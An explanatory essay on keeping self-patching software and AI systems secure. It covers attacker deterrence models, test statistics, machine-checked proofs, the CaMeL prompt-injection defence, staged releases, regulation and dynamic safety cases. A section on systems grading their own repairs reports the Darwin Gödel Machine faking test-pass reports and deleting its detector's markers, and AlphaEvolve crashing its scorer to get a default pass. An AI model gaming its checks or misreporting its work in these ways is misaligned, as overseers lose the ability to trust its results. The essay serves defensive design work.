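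Defenders also don't need to be equally fast with every flaw. Monthly disclosures more than doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but Google saw attackers use only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year. The true share is higher because some attacks go unnoticed. An owner who could identify the exploited flaws in advance would have a much easier job, but nobody can do so reliably.

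### Making attacks unprofitable

Fast repair can also discourage attackers from trying. In Majumdar and Chavan's deterrence game, the attacker sees the defender's discovery rate $m$ and repair rate $\mu$, then chooses a search effort $a$. The attacker's expected profit is

$$\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m} - c_A a.$$

The fraction $ra/(ra+m)$ is the chance that the attacker finds the flaw before the defender does. A successful break-in earns the attacker $v$ per unit of time and lasts $1/\mu$ on average. Searching for the flaw costs the attacker $c_A$ per unit of effort.

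Each extra unit of effort raises the attacker's chance by less than the one before, so at some point more effort no longer pays. For the very first bit of effort, the gain per unit is $vr/(m\mu)$. If that doesn't exceed $c_A$, the attacker's best choice is not to search at all. This is the deterrence condition, $m\mu \ge \theta$, with $\theta = vr/c_A$. Below the threshold, the attacker's best effort leads to a break-in with probability

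$$p = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{m\mu}{\theta}}.$$

The table uses $\theta = 4$ and keeps discovery at $m = 1$. The last column is the chance of a break-in multiplied by its average length.

| Repair rate $\mu$ | Chance of a break-in | Average length of a break-in | Expected time under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 13% | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0% | none | 0 |

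Doubling the repair rate from 1 to 2 would halve the expected time under attack, from 0.50 to 0.25, if the attacker kept searching just as hard. The expected time falls further, to 0.15, because faster repair makes a break-in worth less and the attacker therefore searches less.

### Shorter break-ins that are no rarer

Faster repair doesn't always make break-ins rarer, because an owner who can repair quickly may choose to spend less on finding flaws. Majumdar and Chavan compare an owner who can pay for both discovery and repair with one who can pay only for more discovery. They assume that each unit of time under attack costs the owner 8 and that attacks are cheap enough to raise $\theta$ to 16.

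The owner who can only buy discovery raises $m$ to 2.78 and leaves $\mu$ at 1. The owner who can also buy repair chooses $m = 1.21$ and $\mu = 2.30$. The product $m\mu$ is the same in both cases, so the attacker has a 58% chance of breaking in either way. But the expected time under attack is 0.58 for the first owner and 0.25 for the second. The total cost, spending plus expected damage, is about 5.7 for the first owner and 3.7 for the second.

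These owners would have the same yearly count of break-ins, so anyone checking whether faster repair is working has to record how long each break-in lasts.

Deterrence can also cost more than it saves. In another of the paper's examples, $\theta$ is 4, and each one-unit increase costs 1.5 for $m$ and 2 for $\mu$. Full deterrence would cost about 3.4. Under the cheapest plan, the owner spends about 1.4 and accepts a one-in-three chance of a break-in, with expected damage of about 1.6. The owner saves about 0.4 by letting some attacks succeed. This may be reasonable when the owner bears the damage, but less so when the stolen data belongs to customers, whose losses the owner may not count.

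### Where the game may mislead

Majumdar and Chavan ran simulations that agreed closely with their formulas. The simulations used the same assumptions as the formulas, so they check the mathematics but provide no evidence about real attackers.

Deterrence through fast repair assumes that the attacker can see how well the owner is prepared. Suppose the owner has raised the repair rate $\mu$ to 4, enough to deter an informed attacker, but the attacker believes it is still 1. The attacker will make the usual effort and succeed half the time. Each break-in will last only a quarter as long as the attacker expected, so the attacker will lose money on average, but the owner will still suffer break-ins. Attackers may learn from such losses and leave. Until they do, fast repair limits the damage without deterring them, so the owner has a reason to make the speed of recovery public and believable.

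The model also has only one attacker, with one set of costs. Real owners face many attackers and have to deter the one with the highest $\theta$. That attacker may not be paying for the search. Help Net Security reports that criminals break into companies' cloud accounts and run AI models at the victims' expense, sometimes running up bills of more than $100,000 in a day. If stolen access halves an attacker's costs, $\theta$ doubles from 4 to 8. The owner with $m = 1$ and $\mu = 4$, who was safe before, would then have a 29% chance of a break-in.

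The most doubtful assumption is that the attacker earns a steady income for as long as the break-in lasts. This suits someone who spies on a company for months or rents out its computers. It doesn't suit a thief who copies a database and leaves. Suppose the attacker instead earns a fixed sum $B$ at the moment of the break-in. The repair rate then drops out of the calculation, and the condition for deterrence becomes

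$$m \ge \frac{Br}{c_A}.$$

Fast repair does not make attackers less willing to attack. In the PaperCut campaign, one attacker took control of the victim's whole network within minutes of first access. Help Net Security describes another attacker who used an AI framework to collect thousands of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours. In both cases, a repair the next morning would have stopped further theft but not recovered what the attackers already had.

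Fast repair is therefore a poor substitute for prevention when attackers can do most of their damage quickly. It works better when damage builds up over time, provided the owner notices the break-in. In the game, repair starts at once, but a real system can't respond to an undetected attack.

### Who gains when both sides speed up?

AI makes both attackers and defenders faster. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple models of cyberattacks and land invasions, and concluded that growing investment by both sides tends to favour attackers at first and defenders later.

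A small calculation, simpler than their model, shows why this can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attacker and defender each find any given flaw with the same probability $q$, independently of each other. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it, which has probability $q(1-q)$. The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is then

$$1 - \left(1 - q(1-q)\right)^{10}.$$

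The attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed is 61% when both sides find 10% of flaws. It rises to 94% when both find half, because the attacker finds many flaws and the defender still misses many. It falls back to 61% when both find 90%, and to 9% when both find 99%. On this view, better search tools may increase this risk at first and reduce it later.

In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) model faster discovery of vulnerabilities and find that it could help attackers more than defenders. They also find that automatic exploit writing helps attackers more than automatic patch writing helps defenders. But installing patches faster could matter more than either.

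The two papers conflict less than they seem to. My calculation above assumes that every flaw the defender finds is repaired everywhere, so thorough search is enough for the defender to win. Lohn and Jackson also account for the time that repair takes. If a defender finds every flaw but installs the patches a month later, attackers still have a month to exploit those flaws.

Majumdar and Chavan's formula leads to a similar conclusion. If AI makes the attacker's search ten times as productive and nothing else changes, $\theta$ rises from 4 to 40, and the chance of a break-in rises from 50% to 84%. If the defender's $m$ also rises tenfold, the chance returns to 50%. If $\mu$ rises tenfold as well, the product $m\mu$ reaches 100, far above the threshold, and the attacker gives up. In this model, equal progress in finding flaws therefore leaves the chance of a break-in unchanged, and the defender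 gains an advantage only if recovery speeds up too.

Defenders raise $m$ only by removing flaws, so finding more of them is not enough. Project Glasswing greatly increased discovery, but maintainers had patched so few of its finds that $m$ had risen much less than discovery had.

Getting a new model before attackers do gives defenders only a short head start. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that recent downloadable models perform about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models did four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. The actual head start may be even shorter, because the framework that Google found was already connected to several of the leading commercial models.

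### Patching without the vendor

Organisations could save time by patching software themselves instead of waiting for its vendor. In the essay on Schneier on Security, Adkins, Evron and Schneier imagine a "self-healing network", in which an organisation's own AI agents find and patch flaws in the software it runs, including other companies' products. They expect this to increase security, but ask who would be liable for a bad patch, whether the patch would stay compatible with the rest of the product, and how vendors would react.

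A private patch also avoids the problem that worried Rescorla, because it doesn't tell attackers about the flaw. But if the organisation keeps the flaw to itself, other users of the program stay exposed. If it reports the flaw, the race between attackers exploiting it and users installing the fix begins when the vendor publishes that fix.

The drawback is that every organisation has to check its own patches. A vendor can test one patch for a million customers, and those who install it late benefit from the complaints of those who installed it early. An organisation that writes its own patches loses both advantages, which is serious because quick patches have a poor record. A temporary measure, such as switching off the affected feature until the vendor's patch arrives, might be safer. It may be inconvenient but is easier to reverse than a change to the code.

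### Changing the system before the attacker can use it

Moving target defence keeps changing details of a system that an attacker needs to know, so that the attacker's knowledge becomes outdated before it is useful. The flaw stays in place, and defenders don't need to find it, but exploits for it stop working. The most common version places a program's code and data at random positions in memory, because many attacks on memory flaws depend on knowing these positions.

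Tests show that randomizing a program's memory layout helps, but changing the layout more often may add little. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, attacked a web server whose layout had about 65,000 possible positions. A wrong guess crashed one of the server's processes, which restarted with the same layout, so the attacker could rule out that position and try another. The attack took 216 seconds on average.

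If there are $N$ positions and the layout stays the same, an attacker who rules them out one by one needs about $N/2$ guesses on average. If the layout changes after every guess, the attacker can't rule anything out and needs $N$ on average. Constant change only doubles the average attack time, to about seven minutes here. Adding more possible positions is far more effective. With 4,096 times as many, which modern computers can easily provide, the same attack would take about ten days, and the owner would have a good chance of noticing the crashes.

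Frequent change helps much more against an attacker who uses another flaw to leak the program's layout than against one who guesses it. *Timely Rerandomization for Mitigating Memory Disclosures* (Bigelow, Hobson and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that moves the program's code whenever the program sends output. Anything the attacker learns from that output is out of date before the next input arrives. On standard tests, this slowed programs by an average of 2.1% or less. The defence depends on this timing, because a layout that changed once an hour would give the attacker most of an hour to use the leaked information.

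In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011) analysed several defences that keep changing some detail of a system, and concluded that the benefits are often smaller than people expect. These defences don't affect an attack that doesn't depend on the changing detail. If a hospital's database lets the wrong staff read patients' records, moving the program around in memory won't stop them.

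A self-patching system is to some extent a moving target, even if nobody planned it, because each repair may alter details that exploits for other flaws rely on. This protects the system only if it changes faster than attackers can adapt. Suppose every new version breaks a particular exploit, and the attacker needs a day to rebuild it. With weekly versions, the exploit works 86% of the time, and with daily versions it never works. If AI cuts the rebuilding time to two hours, the exploit works 92% of the time even against daily versions. Rebuilding may well take even less time, because the flaw is the same and only the details have changed.

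The owner of an AI system could try something similar by sending each request to one of several models, chosen at random. GPT-Red's attacks on one model often failed against others. If an attack works against one model in nine, a single attempt succeeds 11% of the time, but an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once. Switching models would help most where one failed attempt blocks the attacker or alerts the owner.

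## How can a test result be carried over to a changed system?

The owner of a system that gets a new version every day can't repeat a month-long security review for each version. They have to reuse old evidence where it still applies and produce new evidence quickly where it doesn't.

### Replaying old attacks

The cheapest method is to store every attack that once worked and run it against each new version. Programmers call such a collection a regression suite. Majumdar and Chavan, who proposed keeping such a list alongside one of harmless requests, write the requirement out for a filter. Let $A_t$ be the stored attacks at round $t$ and $B_t$ the harmless requests, and let $c_{t+1}(x) = 1$ mean that the proposed new filter blocks the prompt $x$. The new filter may replace the old one only if

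$$c_{t+1}(x) = 1 \text{ for all } x \in A_t, \qquad c_{t+1}(x) = 0 \text{ for all } x \in B_t.$$

Majumdar and Chavan also built a small demonstration in Lean, on top of garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses.

This method preserves known fixes, but only for the exact inputs on the list. Retention requires more because it concerns every attack the defence covers, including the many paraphrases nobody has recorded. Majumdar and Chavan note that the owner would need to specify a family of attacks, and give an argument that covers all of it, to extend the guarantee to that family. They also warn that storing a test proves nothing, since the test can stay in a database long after the defence has begun to fail it.

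Replaying attacks gets expensive when a model's answers vary. To show with 95% confidence that a single attack works less than 1% of the time, an owner must see it fail about 300 times in a row, so a suite of 1,000 attacks needs about 300,000 attempts per version. The owner could save money by replaying only the attacks related to the latest repair. That is reasonable for a program whose parts are well separated, but retraining a model can damage answers unrelated to the repair.

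### What 300 clean trials prove

Fresh attacks give evidence about more than the known fixes. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts, drawn at random from some source of attacks, and none succeeds. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean run would be $(1-p)^{300}$. This equals 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

If a system passes 300 trials without a failure, testers can put its failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence, because a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time at any higher rate. For $n$ clean trials, the bound is about $3/n$, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials and one in a million takes about three million.

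The bound applies only to the version the testers attacked and the source they drew their attacks from. An adaptive attacker uses a different source, as when newly trained opponents defeated the Go programs. Even a 1% failure rate is a substantial risk if the attacker can keep trying.

Even if every new version is tested, a system that keeps patching until a test comes back clean can release a version that passed by luck. Suppose each version has a true failure rate of 1%. Each then has about a 5% chance of a clean run, and over 20 rounds the chance that at least one version passes is about 63%.

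Slightly longer tests in later rounds solve this. If the test in round $k$ has an error chance of $0.05/(k(k+1))$, the error chances add up to 5% over all rounds, however many there are. The number of clean trials that round $k$ needs for the 1% bound is then

$$n_k = \frac{\ln\left(20\,k(k+1)\right)}{-\ln 0.99},$$

rounded up. This gives 368 trials in the first round, 1,216 in the hundredth and 1,673 in the thousandth. So an owner can keep a valid bound on every released version through an endless series of repairs, and the cost per round grows very slowly. The catch is that each round needs fresh attacks. Once the repair process has seen a test, it may have fitted the next version to it, and the calculation no longer applies.

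### Comparing the old version with the new one

If the old version has been thoroughly tested, measuring how much the new one differs from it may take less work than testing the new one from scratch. Testers run both versions on the same inputs and look for different behaviour. They only have to judge whether a response is harmful when the two versions behave differently, so they can use large samples.

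If the old version fails on at most a fraction $p$ of attacks, and the new version behaves differently on at most a fraction $d$, the new version fails on at most $p + d$. Suppose the old version withstands all 300 attacks in a test, so $p$ is below 1% with 95% confidence. Suppose also that the two versions behave the same on 30,000 attacks from the same source, so $d$ is below 0.01% with 95% confidence. The new version's failure rate is then below about 1.01%, but with only 90% confidence, because each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong.

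Small differences add up if testers compare each version only with the one before. After 100 releases, the same reasoning gives a bound of about 2%. It is better to compare the latest version directly with the last fully tested one.

A repair is meant to change some behaviour, so a few differences are normal and someone has to review them. Comparing outputs suits ordinary programs and filters, but a retrained model may word nearly every answer differently. Testers then have to compare whether each version refused or complied, which requires a judge. The inputs that matter most may also be too rare for random sampling to find, and an attacker with both versions will search for them.

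### Proofs that a computer checks again

A machine-checked proof covers every input its assumptions allow, so its guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks the testers thought of. After a change, the computer checks the proof again. If the proof still passes, the whole guarantee carries over to the changed system. If it fails, either the change has broken the guaranteed property, or the property still holds but needs a new proof.

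The second possibility can take a lot of work. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the core of a small operating system meets its specification, and recorded how much effort it took to update the proof after later changes. Small local changes were easy to verify again. But one new feature, which affected less than 5% of the code, broke assumptions used throughout the proof. Repairing the proof took about one person-year, or 17% of the original effort.

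A self-patching system would need an AI to repair its proofs along with its code. This is less risky than letting an AI repair its own tests, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. But the AI must not be able to change the statement being proved, since the easiest way to fix a failed proof is to prove something weaker. Saxe's objection also applies, because a proof covers only the properties somebody specified. The seL4 proof assumed correct hardware and a correct compiler, the program that translates the code for the machine. Nobody has defined a harmful answer formally enough for a language model's owner to prove that the model won't give one.

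The purest version of this idea is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. For example, giving a coding agent a seemingly helpful testing tool may confuse the agent if the tool was designed for a different set-up.

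### Removing a whole class of flaw

A patch adds attacks to the covered set $D_t$, but a later change can remove them from that set. Some design changes instead remove attacks from the surface $X_t$. The owner then has to preserve one design decision instead of hundreds of separate repairs.

Memory-safe programming languages are the best-documented case. The compiler for a language such as Rust rejects most code that could read or write memory it shouldn't. Google has written much of the new code in its Android operating system in such languages since about 2019. By Google's figures, memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and to under 20% in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Google left most of the old code in place, but flaws in it were gradually found and fixed, while the new code added few of the same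 kind.

Google estimates that Rust code has about 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in C and C++. The Rust figure is very uncertain because it comes from a single flaw in about five million lines, which developers caught before release. Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to search it for flaws. But even if the true density in Rust were 100 times higher, it would still be one-fiftieth of the density in C and C++.

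That one flaw was in a passage marked "unsafe", where Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks. An AI repairer under pressure to make a program work could do the same, so a check before release should at least count unsafe passages. Memory safety also doesn't prevent other kinds of flaw.

Tight permissions can serve a similar purpose for AI agents. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that separates planning a task from reading untrusted text. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model extracts information from emails and web pages but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every action. If a hidden instruction in an email changes the address that the second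 model extracts, the policy can still block sending a private file there because the address came from an email.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. CaMeL depends on policies that somebody has to write, and it doesn't stop a malicious email from making the agent's summary of that email false. But because the guarantee rests on the ordinary software and the policies, an owner can retrain or replace both models without losing it, which isn't possible with a patched model.

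Restricting what a system can do removes a class of flaw only while the restriction stays in place. Each new tool widens the attack surface, and a self-patching system allowed to edit its own permissions could undo years of protection in one round of patching.

### Releasing a little at a time

Every method so far will let some bad versions through. In a staged release, the owner gives the new version to a small share of users first and watches for trouble. If nothing goes wrong, the owner releases it to everyone else; otherwise, the owner rolls back to the previous version.

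CrowdStrike's security software relies partly on frequently updated detection data, which works much like a filter's rules. In July 2024, the company sent a faulty update of this data to all online customers at once, and it crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. According to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review*, the update had passed an automatic check because the checking program had a bug. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines couldn't start up to receive the correction, and people had to repair them by hand. The company then promised to release such updates in stages.

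A staged release is good at catching crashes and over-refusal, because ordinary users run into these within hours. It is much worse at catching new security holes. In Li and Paxson's sample, half of the incomplete fixes went uncorrected for more than 181 days, and no trial release lasts that long. An attacker who notices a hole during the trial may also keep quiet until everyone has the new version.

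Releasing a security fix in slow stages leaves the machines that don't have it yet exposed, and rolling it back reopens a hole that attackers may have learnt about by then. Switching off the affected feature may be safer.

### When a system grades its own repairs

All these methods assume that somebody runs the tests honestly. AI agents already tend to report incomplete repairs as complete, and an agent that can edit its own code may also be able to edit the test evidence.

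Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the best-known documented case, is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. In each step it reads logs of its performance on programming tasks, then proposes and makes a change to itself. The researchers' software scores the new version on such tasks and adds it to an archive, from which later versions can descend. A test result, rather than Schmidhuber's proof, justifies each change. Over 80 steps, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%, while the underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same.

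When the agent's logs grew very long, its model sometimes wrote out a command to run the tests and a made-up report that they had all passed, without running anything. Sakana AI, which took part in the research, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the fake report then became part of the model's input, so the model treated its changes as tested.

Zhang and colleagues tried to have the DGM fix this fault. They scored each version from 0 to 2 on three tasks, according to whether its logs contained invented tool use and whether it used real tools every time. To detect invented tool use, their software put markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool. They instructed the agent not to change the markers.

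After 150 steps, the best legitimate version had scored 1.67. Another version scored a perfect 2.0 after two changes because it had removed the code that wrote the markers into the log. The detector then had nothing to find, even though the model could still invent results.

Zhang and colleagues treat the invented reports as hallucination, a model's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods, and only the removal of the markers as gaming the score. Sakana AI describes both as the agent hacking its reward function. Neither case proves that the model meant to deceive anyone. The cause matters less to the owner than the effect, because a process that always keeps the highest-scoring version would have kept the one with the broken detector.

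Hiding the detector's code from the agent while it changed itself helped only partly. The researchers report that gaming was more common when the agent could see the code. But the markers the detector looked for were in the agent's own program, and removing them was enough to defeat it. A judge therefore needs its own evidence as well as its own code. If the judge had run each task on a separate machine and recorded every command there, no edit to the agent's program could have removed the record.

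Researchers caught the change because the archive keeps a history of every version. That worked for a short experiment in which a few people read the edits, but it would be much harder with thousands of repairs a week.

Ruiz's *AI building AI* describes similar cases. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve reportedly found inputs that crashed the server scoring it, and the server then gave a passing grade by default. A simple general remedy is to count a crashed test as a failure. Ruiz also describes a study of models that learn from code written by their own earlier versions. When a model reviewed its own output, its acceptance scores could rise while the share of correct code fell. Independent checks such as running tests slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Ruiz works for Fluid Attacks, which sells outside security reviews and so benefits from the conclusion that self-review is unreliable,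 but the DGM experiment also supports that conclusion.

The remedy is to separate three jobs. The tester looks for attacks, the repairer changes the system, and the judge decides whether the new version may go live. If the repairer can't write to the tester's files or the judge's records, it can't delete a failing test or fake a pass. If it also never sees the final test, it can't fit the repair to that test. For example, AIDE², a self-rewriting system that *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions, keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

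A repairer and a judge that are separate programs may still miss the same mistakes. Suppose the repairer writes 100 patches, 20 of them bad, and the judge accepts all 80 good ones. If the judge misses 10% of the bad patches, it lets through 2, so 2.4% of the released patches are bad. If the judge runs on the same model as the repairer and misses most of the same mistakes, it might let through 80% of the bad patches. That is 16 patches, or 17% of those released. Using a different model, a fuzzer or a proof checker as the judge should make shared mistakes less likely.

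The judge also needs protection from outsiders. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes how someone could tamper with the benchmark so that a DGM evolves into a version that writes insecure code. The judge must stay separate from the system even as the system changes itself. In the DGM, the agent could not change the software that chose which versions to develop further. According to Ruiz, a March 2026 successor called DGM-Hyperagents can edit the process that generates its improvements, which leaves fewer parts for an outside judge to rely on.

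### Approving changes in advance

Regulators face the same question whenever an approved product changes. The most developed answer is in US law on medical devices. Normally a manufacturer has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a significant change. In December 2022, Congress added an exception for changes that follow a "predetermined change control plan" the FDA has already authorised.

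The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI. A plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, check and introduce them, and how they affect benefits and risks. The December 2024 edition explicitly covers devices that update themselves automatically. It recommends a held-out test, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance and test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. The guidance is not binding, but the FDA decides whether to authorise a plan.

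The statute also has a rule against drift. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. If the predicate has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the predicate as it was before those changes. Without this rule, each device could differ slightly from the last until the newest had little in common with anything the FDA had reviewed.

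A self-patching system is hard to fit into this scheme because nobody knows in advance which attacks it will have to repair. Under the FDA's 2024 draft guidance for devices in general, as quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". A manufacturer could try to specify the procedure instead, for example weekly retraining on newly found attacks, with release only after a set number of trials on fresh attacks without a failure, but it is unclear whether the FDA would accept such a broad plan. Some repairs may not need a plan, because under FDA guidance from 2017 a software change made solely to strengthen security generally requires no new application, provided it has no other effect on the device. That condition is very hard to establish for a retrained model.

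The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation. The Act also requires developers of these systems to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, and many self-patching systems, including most ordinary chatbots, would fall outside them.

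The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) encourages frequent repairs to most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay, test security regularly and, where technically feasible, deliver security updates separately from new features, which makes it easier to see what a repair has changed. Since 11 September 2026, they must also give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

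This Act defines substantial modification differently. Under its introductory text, a security update doesn't count as one if it is meant to reduce risk and leaves the product's intended purpose unchanged. That is sensible for most patches, since a lengthy assessment would leave users exposed. But a patch meant to reduce risk can increase it, as regressive fixes do. The US scheme requires evidence that a change meets criteria set in advance, while the European rule relies largely on the manufacturer's aim, backed by a general duty to keep testing. The European rule suits urgent repairs better but gives less assurance about each new version.

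### Safety cases that change with the system

An owner who uses several of these methods needs a record of which result supports which claim. A safety case can provide this record. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear plants and railways have long used safety cases. Traditionally, engineers write the case before the system goes into service and revise it occasionally afterwards.

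Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance*, proposed linking a system's safety argument to data from the running system so that engineers could update it continually. Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to advanced AI in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*. They proposed writing parts of the argument in a form that software can check for consistency, and attaching measurable indicators to its claims. When an indicator crosses its threshold, or a component changes, the software flags the claims that may no longer hold. They demonstrated this on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, but did not provide evidence from years of use.

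Consider an AI agent that handles a company's payments. Its safety case might contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | After the model is retrained |
|---|---|---|
| No payment goes out without a person's approval | Proof about the payment software | Still holds, if that software is unchanged |
| Known attacks fail | Regression suite | Needs a replay |
| Under 1% of new attacks succeed | 300 clean trials | Needs fresh trials |
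| The agent rarely refuses legitimate requests | Test on harmless requests | Needs a retest |

Retraining invalidates three of the four results. The first still holds, and it covers the defence that protects the money most directly. A developer who sees this may put more of the protection into parts that repairs don't change.

The people or programs that link claims to components can miss a dependency. If the payment software relied on the model to recognise who had approved a payment, but this link was not recorded, the first claim would fail after retraining and the table would not show it. Letting the self-patching system maintain its own safety case would save a lot of work, but the system would then decide which of its own repairs need checking.
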